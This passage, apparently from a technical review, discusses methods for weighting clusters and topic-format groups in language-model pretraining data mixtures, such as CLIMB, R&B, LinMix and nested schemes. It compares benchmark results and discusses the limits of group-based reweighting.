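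Clustering still has the advantage that nobody needs to design categories. *Topic Over Source* (2025) reports better results from weighting topics found by clustering than from weighting sources. In *CLIMB*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025) began with 1,000 clusters, discarded those with low quality scores to leave 240, and merged these into about 20 (the paper gives 16 in one place and 21 in another). They then searched for a good mixture in three rounds. They trained 64 small models on random mixtures, used a regression to choose promising mixtures for the next 32, and updated the regression to choose mixtures for the last 16.

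A 1-billion-parameter model trained further on the resulting mixture averaged 60.4% accuracy on six reasoning tasks, compared with 59.4% for RegMix, 59.2% for DoReMi and 57.9% for random selection. The 1.2-point lead over DoReMi is partly due to extra information, because the search used validation questions from three of the six tasks, while DoReMi uses no target tasks.

The number of clusters made little difference for Diao and colleagues, whose average accuracy stayed between 59.9% and 60.6% as they varied the initial number from 48 to 2,000 and the final number from 15 to 30. It mattered more in other studies. In *R&B*, Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained on equal amounts of data from each cluster. On three of four datasets, the loss first fell and then rose as they added clusters, and the best number differed widely between datasets. *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of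 Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern, with the best result at 11 clusters, and suggests that finer divisions separate text that has similar effects on training.

Ge and colleagues make this idea precise with gradients, the directions in which each cluster's text would change the model. A good cluster contains examples with similar gradients. If the gradients of two clusters point the same way, training on one also reduces the loss on the other. Their method measures this agreement during ordinary training and raises the weights of clusters that help with the evaluation data. It needs no separate small models and adds about 0.01% to the computation, so the compute needed for a search no longer limits the number of clusters.

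### Finer and nested groups

*LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) weighted the pairs of topic and format jointly, without the product rule. It kept the 288 largest of the 576 pairs, which cover 94% of the corpus. The usual random mixtures failed with this many groups. Each group's weight had to stay below about six times its share of the corpus so that the final run would not repeat any text, and nearly all the mixtures within this limit were close to the corpus proportions. The small models' results therefore differed too little to fit a useful regression. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings never exceeded 0.39, even with 1,024 small models.

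They solve this by making the mixtures as different as possible. They put the groups in random order and give each its maximum weight until the total reaches 100%, then build a second mixture from the same list in reverse. Each small model trains on only about a sixth of the corpus's range of text, and across many models each group is sometimes at its maximum and sometimes absent. A linear regression can then estimate how much each group contributes. The table compares accuracy, in per cent, on ARC (science questions) and HellaSwag for models with 1 billion parameters.

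| Mixture | ARC, 24 topics | ARC, 288 pairs | HellaSwag, 24 topics | HellaSwag, 288 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus proportions | 43.7 | 43.6 | 54.3 | 54.1 |
| RegMix | 49.6 | 44.9 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Olmix | 48.6 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| LinMix | 51.0 | 51.1 | 56.8 | 61.5 |

Moving to finer groups erased most of the gain on ARC with the older search methods. With LinMix, finer groups made no difference on ARC and added almost five points on HellaSwag. Some of the HellaSwag gain may come from the small models, since the experiments with 288 pairs used twice as many of them, each twice as large. Baniecki and colleagues trained each large model only once and did not compare their joint weights with the product of separate topic and format weights.

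Nesting the groups is a compromise that takes less compute. *MergeMix* (2026) first sets weights for four broad domains, then divides each domain's share among its smaller clusters, of which there are 16 in total. This did 0.6% better than equal weights within each domain. *HERMES* (2026) uses DoReMi to weight 256 large groups and fixed rules to sample from smaller groups inside them. Unlike the product rule, a nested scheme can favour tutorials within one topic and news within another. However, the top-level weights may no longer be the best ones after the proportions inside the groups change.

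Chen, Murray and colleagues tested a shortcut in the search for group weights as they added, removed and split groups, ending with 64. After each change, they kept the relative weights of the unaffected groups and treated those groups as one. This took 216 small models in total, compared with 832 for repeating the whole search each time, and kept 95% of the improvement over the corpus proportions. The shortcut worked less well when old and new groups affected the same tasks. After adding source code, for example, they had to reconsider the weight of web pages about software development.

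Xie and colleagues warn that with very fine groups, the group DRO used in DoReMi could put all its weight on a small set of worst-case examples, as CVaR training does. Overlap between groups remains largely unexplored. Wettig and colleagues give each page one topic and leave pages with several topics to future work. Some sources treated as separate also overlap. The C4 dataset, for example, is a subset of Common Crawl, and Chen, Hu and colleagues say it is unclear whether making such sources disjoint would help.

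### Why rough groups can be enough

A grouping for pretraining only has to divide the text into parts that differ in how much they help with the target tasks; it does not have to isolate a particular pattern. A developer can check a grouping by training models on different mixtures of the parts and comparing their benchmark scores, which provide information that the text alone lacks. Lin and colleagues proved that pooled data cannot identify stable features, but this search does not conflict with their proof because the developer is looking for useful text instead.

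Pretraining also has enough data to avoid difficulties that arose with the rare groups in Waterbirds and UrbanCars. The 288 pairs average about 650 million tokens each, and developers can drop the smallest pairs without losing much text. Pretraining usually uses each text only once or a few times, so models are less able to memorise it. The training loss stays well above zero, so the weights on the pairs continue to affect training.

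Language-model pretraining also doesn't require the model's features to be the same in every group. A model needs to distinguish a recipe from a computer program to continue either, so training it against a domain classifier to remove this information would make it worse at predicting text.

A better data mixture does not necessarily make a model rely less on shortcuts, because changing topic weights does not change how reliable a shortcut is within each topic. A higher HellaSwag score could come from better knowledge of everyday life or from better use of superficial cues in the answers, and average accuracy cannot show which.

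The most direct evidence about the worst-off group comes from DoReMi, which lowered the highest loss on any of the 22 Pile sources from 1.71 to 1.46. This doesn't show whether loss also fell for smaller groups within a source, such as speakers of a dialect whose writing makes up a tiny part of the web pages. Mixtures chosen for a few benchmarks can neglect even large groups. The FineWeb-Edu filter raised average task accuracy by 2.6 points but raised perplexity on held-out text from 12.1 to 14.7. When Baniecki and colleagues chose among 24 topics for HellaSwag, their mixture used text from only eight, including health, food and games.
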